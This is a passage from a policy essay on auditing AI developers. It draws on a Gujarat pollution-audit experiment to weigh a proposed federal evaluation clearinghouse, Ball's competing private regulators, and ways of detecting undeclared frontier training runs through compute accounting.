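California's AB 1405 bill, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Registration could keep out people with no relevant skills, but Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited their workload and made them rotate, and they still misreported almost three readings in ten. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced that year, proposed that private bodies certify developers, an idea that depends on competition between those bodies.

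### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the Accord, contains the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It argues that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected. It proposes a new federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, and assign them to audits. Fees from AI companies that opt in would fund the system.

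Two of the four changes in Gujarat were having a neutral body assign auditors and paying them from a common source. The other two, re-testing a sample of the auditors' work and paying auditors for accuracy, are not among the proposal's four recommendations. Duflo and colleagues considered re-testing essential, because without it an assigned auditor can still take a side payment or do a poor job. Accreditation can't fully replace re-testing, since a clearinghouse has to find out that an auditor's reports are wrong before it can withdraw accreditation.

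Re-testing would also need a different design for AI. Suppose a Gujarat auditor measured pollution at ten plants and each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat visit. The chance that nobody would check any of the auditor's work is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If the clearinghouse re-tested one audit in five in full, an AI auditor with a single client would have an 80% chance of escaping a re-test. With perhaps ten large developers in the country, the clearinghouse would do better to re-test part of every audit. The federal testing centre would be an obvious candidate to do the re-testing, if it had the staff.

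A second measurement of an AI model is also harder to compare with the first. Pollution readings taken ten days apart at the same outlet should be roughly similar. AI developers may update a model almost every week, so the re-tester would need a frozen copy of the version the auditor examined. Even then, two honest testers could reach different conclusions about how dangerous the same model is. A bonus for agreement might then reward auditors for guessing what the second tester would say.

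The opt-in fee seems a bigger problem. A Gujarat plant in the reformed group could not choose a different auditor or return to the old rules, but an AI company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the clearinghouse and stop paying the fee. The clearinghouse would therefore have much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants to be hired again. Congress could remove that reason by making membership and fees compulsory, or by giving members a benefit too valuable to give up.

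Independence from politicians may be harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors. But partisan influence could reach a federal clearinghouse as easily as any other agency. In Gujarat, the researchers made the random assignments and raised the money for the fund themselves. They wanted accurate data and had no stake in the factories. The experiment is good evidence of what a neutral clearinghouse can achieve, but it doesn't show that a government would keep one neutral.

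A fixed term of several years would also be sensible for AI auditors, who need time to learn a developer's systems, much as financial auditors have to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. With a fixed term, the auditor would not have to please the company to keep the work.

### Competing private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to take on more of the regulator's job. Each developer could choose one of these bodies to certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against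 weakening their standards to attract developers.

Dean Ball argues that a single government regulator is a poor choice for practical and political reasons. The practical reason is mainly that AI changes faster than agencies usually can. The political reason is that a central regulator is open to capture, which was also Stigler's worry, and if an industry captures the only regulator, nobody is left to object. With several bodies, the public could at least compare their methods and keep the ones that worked.

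The Gujarat experiment counts against letting the developer choose its auditor, as this plan does. Gujarat's old system also used government-licensed private auditors who competed on price. Plants were paying for favourable reports rather than accurate ones, so competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

Having several bodies can even make capture easier. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of becoming lenient, independently of the others. With one regulator, the chance of lenient oversight is 20%. With four bodies, the chance that at least one is lenient is

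1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59,

and a developer that wants lenient oversight needs only one. If a neutral official assigned developers to bodies at random, the chance for each developer would be back to 20%. The calculation assumes that developers can tell which body is lenient and that the government doesn't withdraw its licence in time. Ball's safeguards are meant to prevent this. But the Gujarat board also had the power to strike off auditors, and it was the threat of unannounced re-measurement, together with the other changes, that made reports more accurate.

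A defender could answer that the market for AI oversight would be much smaller than the market for factory audits, so each body's reputation would matter more. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent problems with American corporate auditors and credit rating agencies suggest concentration isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The government would still have to oversee the private bodies, so an industry that had captured the government overseers could weaken all the private bodies at once.

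The proposal's most useful idea for detecting training runs is that regulation should cover the company rather than the individual model, including every model the company develops for internal use. Ball notes that thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed some early reasoning models, which improved through further training after the initial run. A body that certified the whole company could ask about any model, released or not, without first deciding whether it passed a threshold.

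But the legal protection would attract only some developers. A laboratory that trains a model privately and releases nothing has no outside users who could misuse it, so it would gain almost nothing from protection against lawsuits over misuse. Ball also argues that frontier development is "relatively legible to the law" because so few companies do it. That is probably true of the well-known companies, which would be the most likely to join anyway.

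### The company that has no auditor

Gujarat's pollution board had no definitive list of the plants its audit rules covered, just as an AI regulator might not know about an undeclared developer. The researchers started with 633 plants that seemed to qualify and cut the list to 473 after collecting details of what each one produced. About 30% of those filed no audit in the first year, sometimes because the plant said the rules didn't apply to it. An AI company could likewise say that audit rules don't apply to a research model it never plans to sell.

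The reform had no measurable effect on these missing reports. In both years 70% of plants under the new rules filed an audit, compared with 74% and then 64% under the old rules, and neither difference was statistically significant. There was also some evidence that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't file were especially dirty. Better auditors make reports more accurate, but only for plants that accept an audit.

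A developer that does have an auditor could also keep one training run from it. To notice, the auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. A company with OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, has about 620 million chip-days available in a year:

2.9 million ÷ 620 million ≈ 0.5%.

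The auditor could notice the gap left by one such run only if the total balanced to within half a per cent. Larger runs would be easier to see, since a run of 10²⁷ operations would take up nearly 5% of the year's computing. An auditor would have a better chance of finding a run by checking records of individual jobs against the cloud provider's bills. This would differ from the outside auditors' task under the Accord, which is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the company has shown them every model.

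If a company has no auditor, someone else has to raise the suspicion. Two of the Accord's signatories have records that could show a regulator which other companies have enough chips for a frontier training run, because Nvidia sells AI chips and Google rents out computing. But the Accord's four layers cover only how each signatory controls its own models, so neither company has promised to share those records.
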